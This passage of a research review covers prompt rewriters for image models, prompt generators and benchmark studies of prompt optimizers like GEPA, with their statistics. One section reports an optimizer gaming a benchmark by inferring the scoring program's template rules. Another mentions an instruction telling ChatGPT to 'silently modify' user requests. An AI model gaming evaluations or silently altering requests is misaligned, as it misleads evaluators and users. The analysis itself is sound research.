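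They trained GPT-2, a small language model, in two stages, beginning with imitation. They collected 90,000 expert prompts from the website Lexica but had no record of what a beginner would have typed instead, so they made simpler versions of the expert prompts. They cut off the keywords, removed or shuffled some of them, or had another language model rephrase the prompt as ordinary sentences. GPT-2 then learned to turn each simpler version back into the expert's prompt.

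The second stage was reinforcement learning. Promptist rewrites a user's prompt x as y, Stable Diffusion makes images from both, and Promptist receives the reward

R = [A(y) − A(x)] + min(20·C − 5.6, 0) − penalty

Here A is a model's prediction of how attractive people would find the images. C measures how well the new images match the user's original words, according to CLIP, a model that compares images with text. The middle term is negative when C is below 0.28 and zero otherwise, so Promptist loses reward if the images match the request poorly but gains nothing by raising C above 0.28. The penalty discourages Promptist from straying far from what it learned in the first stage.

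This formula lets a gain in attractiveness offset a loss of relevance. On prompts from DiffusionDB, a collection of real users' prompts, rewriting raised the average attractiveness score from 5.47 to 6.26 and lowered the match with the user's words from 0.28 to 0.26. Under the formula, the gain is 0.79 and the loss is about 0.40. Hao and colleagues consider 0.26 relevant enough. The experts' prompts also scored 0.26 for relevance, with an attractiveness of 5.87.

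One of Hao and colleagues' test prompts was "The roof is wet from the rain". Promptist kept the sentence and added "intricate, elegant, highly detailed, digital painting, artstation, concept art, smooth, sharp focus, illustration". The user had not asked for a painting, and someone who wanted a realistic photograph would probably be worse off with the new prompt, even if the image was attractive. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that the Lexica prompts favour artwork over photographs, because most of them name an artist. Three annotators generally preferred the images from Promptist's prompts to those from the original ones, but they couldn't know what the people who wrote the original prompts had in mind.

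NeuroPrompts, a similar system, gives the user more control. Rosenman, Lal and Howard (2023) trained GPT-2 on 600,000 DiffusionDB prompts, then used reinforcement learning to raise PickScore, a prediction of which image people would prefer for a given prompt. The system must also include keywords from six categories, such as artist, style and "vibe". By default it uses at least one of five keywords drawn at random from each category, so some of what it adds to a request is random. Users can choose the keywords themselves and ban phrases they don't want.

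Images made with NeuroPrompts averaged 6.27 on an automatic attractiveness score, compared with 5.92 for the original human prompts and 5.64 for those prompts cut off at the first comma. The cut-off prompts stood in for beginners' prompts, though real beginners may write differently. Rosenman and colleagues suggest that NeuroPrompts beat the human prompts because it had learned, from a very large number of them, which keywords go with attractive images. It copied and pooled what people had learned by trial and error about how Stable Diffusion behaves, but that knowledge doesn't show whether a user wants a painting.

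### Rewriters that add less

Developers have tried to limit what newer rewriters add to a prompt. *PromptEnhancer* (2025) describes a rewriter that reasons in writing before it produces a new prompt. The instructions for generating that reasoning forbid content unrelated to the user's prompt, such as text or watermarks the user never mentioned. *Lens* (2026) instructs its rewriter not to change the objects, actions or setting the user described, and not to introduce important new objects. If a prompt is already detailed, the rewriter should make minimal edits or none. *Lens* used a prompt search to refine these instructions, so the two families of methods can overlap. A search can improve a rewriter's general instructions, and the rewriter can then handle each request without scoring.

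*Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026) calls for "a translator, not an enhancer", meaning a rewriter that intervenes only when the user's intent is unclear. It also sets the standard that rewriting "can only help and never hurt" compared with leaving the prompt alone. This is a sensible aim, but intervening only on unclear prompts doesn't guarantee it. The rewriter has to recognize which prompts are unclear, and it is most likely to misjudge the user's intent on those prompts.

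### Rewriting inside products

Rewriting reached a mass audience in 2023, when OpenAI connected ChatGPT to the image model DALL·E 3. Users typed requests to GPT-4, the language model behind ChatGPT, and GPT-4 wrote the prompts for DALL·E 3. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), GPT-4 added details to vague requests to make the images more compelling. It also enforced OpenAI's policies by removing the names of public figures and describing branded objects in generic terms.

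OpenAI also tuned the rewriting to specify more diverse people, because the people in early test images tended to be white, young and female. Early versions sometimes overdid this, adding people to scenes or giving human attributes to things that weren't human. OpenAI acknowledged that rewriting could change a prompt's meaning, introduce its own biases and fail to match what a user preferred.

OpenAI scored several set-ups on how well the rewriting followed its guidelines. The score was 60.8 with untuned instructions, 64.0 with tuned ones, and 77.1 when a specially trained GPT-3.5 rewrote the prompt a second time. OpenAI launched with the 64.0 version because of trade-offs between performance, delay and user experience. These scores don't measure whether users got the picture they wanted. For example, when GPT-4 removes a politician's name from a prompt, as OpenAI intended, the user doesn't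 get a picture of that politician.

Users could easily miss such changes. A leaked copy of ChatGPT's instructions, reported by the technology news site The Decoder, directed it to "silently modify" descriptions that named or hinted at specific people. But users could read the new prompts by clicking on the images, as software developer Willison (2023) noted. Microsoft also sold access to DALL·E 3 through its Azure cloud service until March 2026. According to Microsoft's *Prompt transformation*, customers couldn't turn the rewriting off, but they received the new prompt with the image. In Microsoft's example, a six-word request grew to 86 words.

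Most current services that rewrite prompts do it by default and let users turn it off. Adobe's *Enhance prompts to generate images* describes a feature of its Firefly image models that refines prompts "in the background". Magic Prompt, a feature of the image service Ideogram, adds more to a basic prompt than to a detailed one, according to Ideogram's *Using Magic Prompt*. Ideogram's *Image Settings* advises users to turn Magic Prompt off if they want the model to follow their exact words or want a chosen style to come through clearly. This suggests that the additions can interfere with choices a user has already made.

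Google's rewriter for its image model Imagen is also on by default. Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter* warns that turning it off may affect image quality and how closely the image matches the prompt. Google's API returns the rewritten prompt only if the original had fewer than 30 words, so a developer who writes a 60-word prompt can't see what, if anything, the rewriter changed. According to Google Cloud's *Turn off Veo on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's prompt rewriter*, the same limit applies to Google's video model Veo, whose rewriter can add camera movements and sound effects.

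OpenAI's newer image tool still uses a chat model to revise prompts automatically, and developers can read the revised version, according to the company's *Image generation*. The table gives examples from each system's developers.

| Rewriter | User's request | Some of what the rewriter added |
|---|---|---|
| Promptist | "A rabbit is wearing a space suit" | Digital art, the name of the painter Greg Rutkowski |
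| DALL·E 3 on Azure | "Watercolor painting of the Seattle skyline" | A sunset, the Space Needle, parks, a snow-covered Mount Rainier |
| Imagen | A raccoon in formal clothes and a top hat, in the style of Van Gogh | A white shirt, a bow tie, dramatic lighting, a blue, green and yellow background |
| Magic Prompt | "Photo of cupcake and strawberries" | Frosting, sprinkles, a rustic and sunlit background |
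| OpenAI's newer image tool | A grey tabby cat "hugging an otter with an orange scarf" | The otter wears the scarf, both animals are cute, the style is "warm, heartwarming" |

### Generators and improvers for text prompts

Prompt rewriting for text models more often serves developers, who need a template that will work on many inputs. Anthropic's prompt generator is meant for beginners and for experienced prompt engineers who want to save time. Anthropic calls the tool's output a "jumping-off point for further testing and iteration", so developers still have to test the prompt themselves.

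Anthropic's prompt improver starts from an existing template. Developers can also supply example inputs with ideal outputs and notes on what is wrong with Claude's outputs. As Anthropic describes it, the improver finds any examples in the template, drafts a version with clear sections, adds detailed instructions for reasoning, and updates the examples to match. At its release in November 2024, the improver did not test the new prompt against benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic adds Claude-powered prompt optimizer to its AI development console*. Unlike with ProTeGi, the developer has to find the errors and test the edit, or use a separate tool that tunes prompts against an evaluation set.

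A generator also has to decide which prompting techniques to use. In *Automatic Prompt Generation via Adaptive Selection of Prompting Techniques*, Ikenoue, Tashiro and Kuroyanagi (2025) grouped tasks by the similarity of their descriptions and had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro choose three or four of 15 techniques for each group. Gemini chose from written descriptions of the techniques, without seeing how well they scored on the tasks. Every group got a role for the model to play, either an emotional appeal or mild pressure, and a method of reasoning, such as working step by step. Some also got a fourth technique, such as ignoring irrelevant information. When a user describes a new task, the system finds the most similar group and writes a prompt with that group's techniques.

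Ikenoue and colleagues tested the method on 23 hard reasoning tasks, with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the task model and 10 trials per task. Average accuracy was 28.0%, compared with 24.7% for prompts from Anthropic's generator and 23.9% for the benchmark's original prompts. Much of that lead came from an object-counting task, where accuracy rose from 10.8% with the original prompt to 70.0%. Without that task, the averages are 26.0% for the method, 25.3% for Anthropic's generator and 24.5% for the original prompts. The method beat the original prompts on 13 tasks and did worse on 10. On a task about geometric shapes, accuracy fell from 33.6% to 17.6%, a drop that testing on even a few dozen labelled examples would probably have revealed.

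These figures also leave out responses that didn't give an answer in the required form, including those that ran out of space before reaching one. A user would count those as failures. Ikenoue and colleagues excluded them to isolate each prompt's effect on correctness, and they report the stricter scores separately.

### Guessing what the user wants

A rewriter can improve the wording of a request, but it doesn't have the facts the user left out. Given "Write a toast for Taylor", from Subramonyam and colleagues, it can add instructions for warmth and humour, but it has no information that Taylor is retiring. If it makes up an occasion, the task model will treat that as part of the request.

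Rewriting a prompt is useful if the rewriter fills in missing or ambiguous details better than the task model would. A picture of Seattle needs a time of day, and if neither the user nor the rewriter specifies one, the image model will. The request for a cat "hugging an otter with an orange scarf" doesn't make clear which animal has the scarf, so without a rewrite, the image model would have had to settle that too. A language model's general knowledge may well help it fill such gaps when a request is vague. But a rewriter can also override something the user did specify, and in one randomized experiment, rewriting cut DALL·E 3's advantage over DALL·E 2 by nearly 58%, as The Decoder reported.

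One remedy is to show users the rewrite. Google's web console has a tool that displays the new prompt and lets the user edit it before the image is made. Firefly makes the image first, then offers a button that reveals the new prompt for editing. NeuroPrompts can display images from the original and rewritten prompts side by side. This comparison is probably the most useful of the three for a beginner, who can tell which picture looks right but may not know what "artstation" does to a prompt, though it requires making two images. Reading the rewrite also takes effort, and few people who typed a six-word prompt about Seattle will want to check an 86-word version.

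This remedy may become less useful as image models do more of the planning themselves. OpenAI's *GPT-Image-2.6 prompting guide* describes a setting that controls how much the model plans before it draws, with the highest level as the default. OpenAI's example prompt asks for a football team celebrating a championship but doesn't specify the trophy's design. The trophy had a crown at the low setting and a laurel wreath at the medium setting. At the high setting, a large sign moved from in front of the team into the stands. These choices may not appear in any rewritten prompt, so users may have to find them in the picture.

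A system could instead ask the user questions before making an image, such as whether the skyline should be at sunset. This suits people who haven't decided what they want, because the questions prompt them to decide. But answering takes time, and a user with a simple request may find a wrong first picture less annoying than five questions. *T2I-Copilot* (2025) describes a related design, in which several AI agents interpret a prompt and the user can then correct the image over several turns, such as by asking for a larger dog. Participants in its user study chose the image that best represented a prompt's content. People can make that choice without having written the prompt, so the study is weak evidence on whether the exchange helps users get the picture they had in mind.

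## Benchmark experiments: optimized prompts against their starting prompts

Most of the evidence that prompt optimizers work comes from one kind of experiment. Researchers fix the task model, write a starting prompt, run the optimizer on training and validation examples, and score the starting and final prompts on a test set. The test set has to be separate because an optimizer keeps the best of many candidates. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) calculates that the best of 36 prompts can gain 2.7 points by chance alone. When the test set is separate, a clear difference in scores must come from the prompt, since nothing else has changed.

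### The starting prompt

The starting prompt is usually minimal. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026) gave every model the same sentence: "Solve the chess puzzle by finding the single best move." They kept it short on purpose to see how well different optimizers could improve it, and they did not test whether optimizers beat the best manual prompts. GEPA's experiments also began with simple prompts, such as a one-line instruction to turn a question and a summary into a search query. Few experts would leave such prompts as they are. A gain over one of them shows that the optimizer can find a better prompt, but only a comparison with expert prompts can show whether an expert could have done as well.

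A very bad starting prompt can make an optimizer look effective. Agrawal and colleagues used GEPA to search for prompts that lowered GPT-5 Mini's score on competition maths. GEPA added trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins, and accuracy fell from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model copied the placeholder for the answer instead of filling it in. An optimizer that started from this prompt could gain 66 percentage points by deleting the trivia.

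### GEPA on six tasks

Agrawal and colleagues tested GEPA on six tasks with two models. HoVer resembles HotpotQA, but the model checks claims instead of answering questions. IFBench tests whether a model obeys precise instructions about its output. In PUPA, a model must get help from an outside model without revealing the user's private information. AIME 2025 and LiveBench-Math contain maths problems. The table gives test scores in percent.

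| Task | Qwen3 8B: start | GRPO | MIPROv2 | GEPA | GPT-4.1 mini: start | MIPROv2 | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.3 | 43.3 | 55.3 | 62.3 | 38.0 | 58.0 | 69.0 |
| IFBench | 36.9 | 35.9 | 36.2 | 38.6 | 47.8 | 49.2 | 52.7 |
| HoVer | 35.3 | 38.7 | 47.3 | 52.3 | 46.3 | 48.3 | 51.7 |
| PUPA | 80.8 | 86.7 | 81.6 | 91.9 | 78.6 | 83.4 | 94.5 |
| AIME 2025 | 27.3 | 38.0 | 20.0 | 32.0 | 49.3 | 51.3 | 59.3 |
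| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 46.6 | 52.0 | 58.2 | 61.8 | 64.1 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 47.8 | 54.9 | 53.0 | 58.7 | 65.2 |

On Qwen3 8B, GEPA beat GRPO, which changes the model's weights, by about 6 points on average, using about a sixth as many rollouts (3,936 per task). GRPO won on AIME, and the two were less than a point apart on LiveBench-Math. In the main comparison, GRPO trained only a small set of added weights, which is a common way to save money, but Agrawal and colleagues got a similar result when they retrained the whole model. GEPA also beat MIPROv2 on every task with both models. With Qwen3 8B, MIPROv2's prompt scored below the starting prompt on three of the six tasks, so an optimizer can make a prompt worse even when it checks its candidates on validation examples.

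GEPA's gains were uneven. With GPT-4.1 mini, it gained 31 points on HotpotQA and between 5 and 16 on each of the other tasks, so HotpotQA accounts for over 40% of the total. Another way to compare tasks is by the share of errors that the new prompt removed:

share removed = (new score − starting score) / (100 − starting score)

By this measure, GEPA removed 74% of GPT-4.1 mini's errors on PUPA and 50% on HotpotQA, but only about 10% on HoVer and 9% on IFBench. In both PUPA and HotpotQA, a few general rules about which details to leave out or what to search for next apply to nearly every example.

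The AIME result needs more caution. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so GPT-4.1 mini's gain of 10 points is equivalent to three problems. Chen (2026), in *Simplicity Goes Far*, repeated the six-task experiment and got a starting score of 40.0% on AIME with the same model, where Agrawal and colleagues had 49.3%. With Qwen3 8B, the starting scores were 20 points apart. Because of these gaps, which different settings presumably explain, a final score is comparable only with a starting score from the same experiment. Over all six tasks, GEPA's advantage with GPT-4.1 mini was similar in the two experiments, at 10.9 points in Chen's and 12.2 in the original.

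### How much of the gain requires a sophisticated search

GEPA reads failures and carefully chooses which prompts to edit, but it also tries many prompts and keeps the best. Chen wanted to know how much trying many prompts and keeping the best achieves alone. His control method, which is close to APE, shows a language model a few random training examples, asks it for a prompt, tests that prompt on 15 to 50 validation examples, and keeps it if it scores higher than the best so far. It never reads a failure or edits an earlier prompt.

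With GPT-4.1 mini, the control averaged 61.14% over the six tasks, the same as GEPA, and used 55% fewer rollouts. It did better on PUPA, IFBench and HoVer, though on HoVer it needed as many rollouts as GEPA. GEPA led by 6 points on HotpotQA and by almost 5 on LiveBench-Math. A larger budget cut the HotpotQA gap to 1.3 points. On LiveBench-Math, extra rollouts raised the control's validation score but lowered its test score. Chen ran most searches only once, so the exact tie is partly luck.

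GEPA and the control both far outscored the starting prompts, which averaged 50.2%, so most of GEPA's gain over a minimal prompt doesn't depend on the more elaborate parts of its method. A capable language model that has seen a few examples can write a much better prompt than the starting one, and a validation set can identify it. GEPA seems to have an advantage on tasks with several reasoning steps, where it helps to know which step failed. Its prompts are also longer. For the PUPA module that removes private details, the control's prompt had 742 characters and stated one rule. GEPA's prompt had 6,074 characters and many exceptions, and it scored 4 points lower.

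### Chess puzzles

GEPA's six tasks come from public benchmarks, which models may have seen in training. Lesort and colleagues wanted a task that researchers could easily score and renew, so they chose chess. They took 1,118 puzzles from Lichess, a chess website, and used 559 for optimization and the other 559 for testing. The model gets each position as text with a list of the legal moves, and solves a puzzle only if it finds every move of the solution. These puzzles are also public, but the researchers' scripts can build a new set from recent games.

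The experiment tested six optimizers on eight task models, three times each, with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the optimizer model. The optimizers were GEPA, MIPROv2, SIMBA, two versions of DSPy's bootstrapping, and COPRO, which rewrites instructions using only scores. For each model, the table gives the percentage of test puzzles solved with the starting prompt and the change with the best and worst optimizers. An asterisk marks a statistically significant gain.

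| Task model | Start | Best optimizer | Worst optimizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 5.84 | +0.06 | −0.89 |
| Jev 1.13 | 7.27 | +2.03* | +0.42 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 8.47 | +1.97* | −0.24 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.63 | +0.65 | −1.02 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.49 | +1.79* | 0.00 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 26.30 | +7.57* | +0.71 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 31.72 | 0.00 (prompt unchanged) | −8.52 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 31.90 | +0.84 | −2.98 |

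Four of the eight models made statistically significant gains, but only Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite gained a lot. At their best, the other three solved 10 or 11 more puzzles out of 559. Lesort and colleagues didn't correct for the number of tests they ran. If no optimizer had worked, about two of the 43 comparisons with a changed prompt would have been significant by chance. Fourteen were significant, so some of the small gains are probably real.

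No optimizer raised the average score of GPT-5.6 Luna. Two found nothing better than the starting prompt in any run and correctly returned it. The simpler bootstrapping method still added solved puzzles and lowered accuracy from 31.7% to 23.2%. Solved puzzles helped Flash Lite, however. Its best prompts came from SIMBA and averaged 930 characters, 78% of which were examples. They moved the model from behind Luna and Muse Spark to ahead of both. GEPA improved the average for six of the eight models but raised Flash Lite's by less than a point.

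Using a prompt on a model it wasn't tuned for raised the average score in 31 of 49 cases, lowered it in 16 and made no difference in two. The prompt tuned for Jev, a model that picks from the list of legal moves instead of writing text, helped all seven other models, and raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's score higher than any prompt tuned for DeepSeek itself. The Flash Lite prompt made five of seven other models worse. On GEPA's tasks, Agrawal and colleagues tuned prompts with Qwen3 8B and used them unchanged on GPT-4.1 mini. These prompts raised its scores by 9 points on average, more than MIPROv2 or TextGrad did by tuning on GPT-4.1 mini directly. Prompts that explain how a task works should carry over better than ones that exploit a model's habits, but the only way to be sure which kind an optimizer has produced is to try the prompt on the second model.

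Solving more puzzles didn't clearly make the models better at chess. Lesort and colleagues had three of the improved models play up to ten moves at a time against Stockfish, a strong chess program, from ten positions. They measured how much worse each move was than Stockfish's choice. The average loss per move fell slightly for all three models, but not by a statistically significant amount. Qwen was checkmated in 9 of 30 games with its new prompt and 14 with the old one, but that difference may be due to chance. Every puzzle has a winning tactic, while most positions in a game don't, so a prompt that tells the model to look for checks and captures may not help much in a game.

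### What a better prompt can fix

Luna missed 68% of the puzzles, and six optimizers couldn't reduce that figure. A model's error rate is therefore a poor measure of its headroom, the part of its errors that a better prompt could remove. Yang and Li (2026), in *Compile as Hypothesis*, divide errors into three types according to their cause:

- **Knowledge.** The model lacks a fact or an ability that the task needs.
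- **Output length.** The model runs out of space before it finishes its answer.
- **Format.** The model could do the task but misreads the instructions or puts the answer in the wrong form.

They argue that better prompts can fix only the third type. Their main tests used Qwen3.8-flash, a reasoning model, on financial analysis, contract extraction and maths. None of the four kinds of optimizer they tried produced a statistically significant gain. On financial analysis, for example, GEPA changed the score by 0.0024 on a scale from 0 to 1. One method, which first adjusted the prompt according to a profile of the model's strengths and weaknesses, lowered the financial analysis score from 0.67 to about 0.13 or 0.14 in three runs.

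Yang and Li also tested two of the causes directly. When they limited answers to 150 tokens, the score fell to 0.15, and none of six approaches raised it. To test knowledge, they used very hard, expert-written questions from the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam. Each approach got 2 or 3 of 30 questions right. GEPA added some rules about chemical notation and physics to its prompt, but they didn't help with the test questions. On 190 graduate-level science questions, GEPA proposed 28 prompts and accepted none.

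These null results are weaker evidence than they look. In the main runs, the optimizers had five examples to learn from and eight for choosing among prompts, while GEPA's original experiments used validation sets of up to 300. A search with so little data could easily miss a better prompt. The test sets had only 20 examples. Yang and Li treat differences below 0.01 as noise, based on repeated runs of the same prompt, but those runs all used the same 20 examples, so they don't measure how much the score would change with a different 20. Some tasks also left almost no room for improvement, since the model already scored 0.98 on contracts and solved all 60 AIME problems.

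The division into three types is still useful, and it fits FAPO's run on HotpotQA, where better prompts fixed wordy answers but most of the remaining errors came from the search step. But format and knowledge are less distinct than Yang and Li suggest. A prompt can supply knowledge if the same few facts help with many examples, which is why GEPA's instructions include a request for domain-specific facts. For example, a prompt can hold a shop's refund policy, but not the knowledge needed for 30 unrelated expert questions.

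Experiments with agents provide more examples of errors that a better prompt can fix. In *Coding Agents are Strong Prompt Optimizers*, Singh, Gautam and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini, with its reasoning mode off, on household tasks in a simulated home, two kinds of customer service, and spreadsheet editing. GEPA raised scores by an average of 10.9 points, though on one of the customer-service tasks its prompt scored slightly below the starting prompt. A coding agent that read a fixed set of records once and wrote a new prompt without scoring any candidates raised scores by an average of 16.6 points. By counting across all the records, it found, for instance, that 123 of 284 calls to one tool were exact duplicates, which GPT-5.4-mini could avoid when instructed to. GEPA was limited to a small number of scored runs (120), and the test sets had only 40 or 50 tasks, so the ranking of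 the two methods is less certain than the finding that optimized prompts helped.

### An optimizer that learned the scoring rules

Yang and Li report one large gain, which came when GEPA optimized the financial analysis prompt for GPT-6. GEPA had not improved Qwen3.8-flash's score on the same task. The new GPT-6 prompt included a section of "style rules" with a required template for the summary and a warning that violations would score zero. These rules were not in the starting prompt. They came from the scoring program, and GEPA's reflection model inferred them from feedback on failed answers.

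The size of this gain is unclear. Yang and Li put it at 0.14, but they also report that the score rose from 0.7039 to 0.8914, a gain of 0.19. The smaller figure fits a second measurement of the optimized prompt, which scored 0.8441. Removing the style rules lowered the score to 0.8092, so they attribute about 0.035 of the gain to learning the scoring rules and the remaining 0.105 to better task instructions. The two measurements of the full prompt differ by 0.047, more than the effect they attribute to the style rules, so this split is a rough guess, though most of the gain probably came from the rest of the prompt.

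Yang and Li call the style rules gaming, but whether that is fair depends on why the scoring program required the template. If the people who use these summaries need the template, the optimizer found a requirement that the starting prompt should have contained, and a person who knew about it could have added it quickly. If the template was only a convenience for the scoring program, the higher score doesn't benefit users. Someone who reads the prompt and knows what the summaries are for can tell which case applies, which the benchmark score doesn't show.

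### Which edits help

An optimizer's final gain combines the effects of many edits, some of which may have lowered accuracy. Gong and Wen (2026) studied edits individually in *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*. They collected 2,095 pairs of consecutive prompts from MIPROv2 runs on 11 benchmarks, with five task models including GPT-5.2, and recorded what each edit added and how accuracy changed. For each feature, such as a reminder to check one's work, they compared edits that added it with edits that didn't.

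A plain comparison would mislead because optimizers may add reminders mainly to prompts that are doing badly. Gong and Wen therefore used the state of the prompt before each edit to estimate how likely the optimizer was to add the feature, and gave more weight to edits that were unlikely given that state. This makes the two groups more alike in the ways the researchers measured. They present the results as associations, not causes, because the weighting can't correct for unmeasured differences and one edit often adds several features at once.

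Four associations survived a correction for the number of comparisons:

| What the edit added | Type of task | Difference in accuracy change |
|---|---|---|
| General directives ("make sure to", "do not") | Maths | −10.3 points |
| Demands for brevity or simplicity | Logic | −8.3 points |
| Redundant or irrelevant material | Step-by-step symbol tasks | −6.0 points |
| Prompts to monitor one's own reasoning | Step-by-step symbol tasks | +6.2 points |

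The maths figure comes mostly from one set of simple arithmetic problems. Models already got about 97% of the maths questions right, so an edit could lower the score much more than raise it. The logic result is more plausible as a general lesson. A model that works out its answer in writing will probably do worse if the prompt tells it to be brief, yet brevity helped FAPO on HotpotQA. Because the same edit can help on one task and hurt on another, a fixed list of good prompting habits is a poor substitute for testing.

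Gong and Wen also found almost no relationship between a prompt's error rate, which they call "headroom", and the gain from the next edit. The rank correlation was 0.047, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Error rate is probably a poor measure of the room for improvement, because errors are common both on tasks that prompts can improve and on tasks that they can't.

### Why some searches find nothing

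Even when a better prompt exists, an optimizer has to recognize it from a limited number of noisy scores. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *p1*, worked out when this is possible. Suppose that an optimizer has N candidate prompts and tests each by sampling M answers to a single question. Prompt n has a true chance pₙ of producing a right answer, and p̄ is the average of these chances. The observed scores will vary between prompts, and the expected variance is

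(N − 1)/N² · Σₙ pₙ(1 − pₙ)/M + (1/N) · Σₙ (pₙ − p̄)²

The first term is noise, because a model may answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time. The second term is the real difference between prompts. If two prompts have true chances of 50% and 60% of producing a correct answer, then with one answer from each, the noise term is 0.1225 and the real difference is 0.0025, so noise is 49 times larger. With 100 answers from each, noise is about half the real difference, and the optimizer has a good chance of picking the better prompt.

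Gao and colleagues used a small Qwen model to measure both the differences between prompts' scores and the noise in those scores. The differences were larger than the noise on IFBench but smaller on AIME. Consistent with this, GEPA raised the IFBench score from 35.0% to 39.1% and left the AIME score at about 47%. Adding more maths questions didn't make the prompts easier to tell apart, because different prompts did better on different questions and their average scores over a large set were nearly equal.

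To address this, they used reinforcement learning to train a prompt writer on very few questions, chosen because prompts' scores on them differed. Training on just two AIME problems from 2024 produced a prompt that raised accuracy on the 2025 problems from 47.0% to 54.0%. The prompt contains no maths. It tells the model to write down its thinking unedited, including doubts and dead ends, which probably made it reason at greater length. This was the best result from several selections of questions. Training on another pair raised accuracy by 3 points, training on one question lowered it, and an even smaller Qwen model improved little with any selection.

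In the AIME experiment, a prompt that gained 7 points existed even though neither GEPA nor reinforcement learning on all 30 training problems had found any gain. When an optimizer fails, the model may have no room to improve, or the search may have missed a better prompt. Luna's chess results and Yang and Li's null results don't show which explanation is right, except on tasks where the model was already close to a perfect score.

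### Whether stronger models gain less

Many people expect prompt optimization to matter less as models improve, since a strong model can interpret a vague prompt and makes fewer mistakes to begin with. Some evidence supports this. Yang and Li's reasoning model solved every AIME problem without help, and Luna, one of the strongest task models in the chess experiment, gained nothing from optimization.

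But many weaker models gained nothing either. GPT-4o Mini had the lowest starting score at chess and barely changed. *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (Krazius, Schlippe and Libbrecht, 2026) tested an optimizer that rewrites prompts after errors, using GPT-4o Mini on six reasoning and fact-checking tasks. The optimized prompts averaged about 74%, compared with 74.5% for the starting prompts. The starting prompts already specified the exact answer format, which may have removed the easiest gains. In *Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 49% of 72 optimization runs on the small model Claude Haiku scored below an unoptimized prompt, although all six methods helped on one task.

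Weak models have another disadvantage when they have to improve their own prompts. In *Grammar-Guided Evolutionary Search for Discrete Prompt Optimisation*, Hazman, Pham and colleagues (2025) tried three existing optimizers on three fairly small models, with long prompts for technical tasks. The optimizers sometimes made the prompts much worse. Hazman and colleagues suggest that such optimizers rely on a large model's ability to spot what is wrong with a prompt. A stronger optimizer model can help, but the small model still has to follow the resulting longer prompt.

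Some of the largest gains went to more capable models. GEPA improved GPT-4.1 mini more than Qwen3 8B, Flash Lite, which had the third-highest starting score at chess, gained the most there, and GPT-6 improved on a task where Qwen3.8-flash did not. A stronger model has fewer errors to fix on an easy task, but on a hard one it may make better use of good instructions. None of these experiments varied only the model's strength. The chess experiment also didn't test optimized prompts on its strongest model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, which solved 55% of the puzzles but served only as the optimizer model.

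A developer deciding whether to try optimization can learn more from the task than from the model's ranking. Reading a few dozen errors will often show whether they come from missing instructions or missing ability. Writing ten quite different prompts and scoring each one several times on the same examples also takes little effort. If the prompts' scores differ by more than repeated runs of one prompt do, a search can use those differences to look for a better prompt. If they don't, a better prompt may still exist, as it did for AIME, but it would be hard for an ordinary search to find.

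## Statistical checks on reported gains

Many gains from prompt optimization are only a few percentage points, and the prompt that produced them is usually the highest scorer of many tested. The highest of many scores tends to be high partly by luck, which statisticians call the winner's curse. According to *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026), this happens whenever researchers compare alternatives on the same labelled data, even if they don't train a model on those data.

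### How much luck to expect

Suppose 36 new prompts are all exactly as good as the starting prompt. Each measured difference from the starting prompt has an independent standard error of 1 point, so luck typically moves it about 1 point up or down. The largest of 36 independent draws from a normal distribution averages 2.1 standard errors above the mean, so the top-scoring prompt will appear about 2.1 points better than the starting prompt. Someone who tested it as if it were the only candidate would call any gain above 1.96 points statistically significant, and there is a 60% chance that at least one of the 36 exceeds that threshold.

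The bias grows slowly with the number of prompts, from 1.2 points for the best of 5 to 2.5 for the best of 100. The size of the test set matters more. If every prompt is right 75% of the time, each score has a standard error of 1 point with about 1,900 examples and 3.1 points with 200. With 200 examples, the best of 36 independent scores would be about 6.5 points too high. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomized experiments, finds that the bias shrinks when one option is clearly better than the rest.

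Real candidates are not independent. All 36 gains come from subtracting the same starting score, and similar prompts get mostly the same examples right. If every pair of gains had a correlation of 0.5, the expected best gain would fall from 2.1 points to 1.5. Correlations in a real set of prompts vary too much for such a formula, so researchers use a bootstrap, which reuses the answers they already have:

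1. Draw a new test set of the same size from the old one at random, putting each example back after drawing it. Some examples will appear several times and others not at all.
2. Score the starting prompt and every candidate on this set, and work out each candidate's gain.
3. Subtract the candidate's gain on the original test set. What remains is luck, centred on zero, as if no candidate were better than the starting prompt.
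4. Record the largest of these numbers.
5. Repeat several thousand times.

The average of the recorded numbers is the chance baseline, the gain expected from the best candidate if none were really better. The p-value is the share of recorded numbers that are at least as large as the observed gain. Scoring every candidate on the same resampled examples preserves the correlations between their scores.

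### Three benchmarks

In *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, Marchenko and Somov applied this test to claims that a prompt helps the group on which a model performs worst. They used three yes-or-no tasks. In CivilComments, the model decides whether an online comment is toxic, with comments grouped by which of eight identities they mention. In MultiNLI, it decides whether one sentence contradicts another, in ten genres of text. In the third task, it detects toxic comments in six languages.

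The study used Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small open model, as the task model. It ran six prompt optimizers on CivilComments (APE, ProTeGi, EvoPrompt, GEPA, GPO and PRIME) and three or four of these on the other tasks. It also included 11 one-line edits of each starting prompt that changed only how strict the model should be when unsure. Each group's score is its balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two possible answers. A prompt's worst-group gain is its lowest group score minus the starting prompt's lowest group score.

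| | CivilComments | MultiNLI | Toxicity in six languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimized prompts + edits | 25 + 11 | 22 + 11 | 9 + 11 |
| Test examples | 3,584 | 4,991 | 2,907 |
| Best worst-group gain (points) | 1.9 | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| Chance baseline (points) | 2.7 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| p-value | 0.74 | 0.014 | 0.13 |

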